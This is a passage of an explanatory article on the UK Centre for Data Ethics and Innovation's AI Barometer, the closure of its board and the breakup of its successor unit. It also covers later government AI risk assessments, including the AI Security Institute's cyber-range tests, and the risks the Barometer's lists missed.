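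The board closed four days later. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the government had disbanded the board without a public announcement. It contrasted the board's interest in present uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud, with Rishi Sunak's focus on more dramatic dangers. Viscount Camrose, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in October that members had served fixed terms ending in September and that the CDEI would now draw on expertise from across the department. Both accounts can be true, because the government let the board end when its members' terms did.

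The CDEI kept its name until 6 February 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to the official notice, the new name highlighted the unit's role in developing tools for responsible use of AI. The change dropped the word "ethics" but left the remit the same, as the minister Ian Murray confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

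DSIT then divided up the unit. A farewell blog post of 22 January 2025, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), gives the new arrangements:

- The Government Digital Service took the work on responsible AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technology.
- The AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, an annual £1 million award for AI projects.
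- The Digital Inclusion team took the research on public attitudes.

Murray described the same arrangement in October 2025. No team on the list has the job of comparing AI risks across sectors. The Government Digital Service has since set up its own advisory panel. *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists among the members Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who was the CDEI board's last interim chair.

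### Later government assessments of AI risk

The government continued to assess AI risks, but it used different methods and looked at mostly different risks. Before the Bletchley summit, DSIT and the Government Office for Science published reports on frontier AI. The government's 2024 response to its white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, says these reports laid the groundwork for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety.

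The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) contains five scenarios for 2030. Each combines different assumptions about a few large uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how well safety measures work. In one scenario AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it disappoints. The scenarios aren't forecasts or ranked by likelihood. Policymakers can use them to check whether a plan would still work in each future, which is sensible when experts disagree about what AI will be able to do. They are less helpful to an official deciding which of 25 existing problems to deal with this year.

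The National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats to the country, looks more like the Barometer because it also scores likelihood and impact. But it uses fixed bands. In the 2023 edition, the highest likelihood band means a chance above 25%, and each score refers to a reasonable worst-case scenario. Floods and cyberattacks can therefore be plotted on the same chart, which isn't possible with the Barometer's scores for finance and health. The 2023 register left AI off that chart and treated it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that can make many emergencies more likely or more severe.

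The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models directly, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2020 the finance panel had treated AI as a target of such attacks. Its top risks included cyberattacks with a higher impact, because attackers could exploit weaknesses in banks' AI systems and because opaque systems would make the damage hard to trace. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run.

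A test like this shows whether a model can do something, which a panel could only guess at. It doesn't give the probability that a real company will suffer such an attack, which also depends on the safeguards, the defenders and the attackers' motives. In the institute's test, the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Many of the Barometer's risks would also be hard to test this way. For example, whether warehouse workers can object to being monitored depends on their contracts, their union and the job market, none of which a test of the software would measure.

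Some in Parliament thought the government had moved too far towards frontier risks. According to a summary by SCL, a technology law society, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models found that the government had come to focus on a narrow view of AI safety, and called for more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. CDEI staff led the drafting of the government's reply to the inquiry.

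### What the risk lists left out

The Barometer can be criticised for missing general-purpose AI. Within three years of the first edition, millions of people were using chatbots that could write essays and code, and the Barometer's lists of top risks had not prepared readers for them.

This criticism is mostly unfair to the first edition. The CDEI asked panellists about the next three years and concentrated on technology that organisations were using or about to use. It had survey results by January 2020, so the three years ended around the start of 2023, a couple of months at most after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The CDEI had also noticed some of what was coming. It mentioned synthetic media (audio, images or video produced by AI) as an application that researchers had yet to study in depth, and the cost of detecting deepfakes as a problem for investment.

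The second edition is harder to defend. If its panels worked to the same three-year horizon, they were looking ahead to late 2024. OpenAI had been offering its GPT-3 language model to software developers since 2020. Yet the top risks common to all three sectors, such as bias and weak consent, apply more to systems that make decisions about people than to systems that write for them. The education panel looked closely at automated essay marking, but within a year or so teachers were more worried about AI-written essays.

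Three months earlier, the National AI Strategy had already said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities that does not act as people intend. The strategy tasked the Office for AI with coordinating work on such risks and promised new horizon-scanning functions. The CDEI could reasonably regard that as someone else's job, and a panel of recruitment specialists would have had little to add on it. But language models were already a commercial product, so they were well within the Barometer's scope.

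The Barometer's sector-by-sector format may have made the risks of general-purpose models easier to miss. In 2020, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit model usually had different makers and different faults, so it made sense to ask separate panels about them. A general-purpose model can underlie both, and a security flaw in it would expose the hospital and the bank at once, along with any school that uses it. The Barometer could record that several sectors faced a similar risk, but it could not show that one failure might affect them all at the same time.
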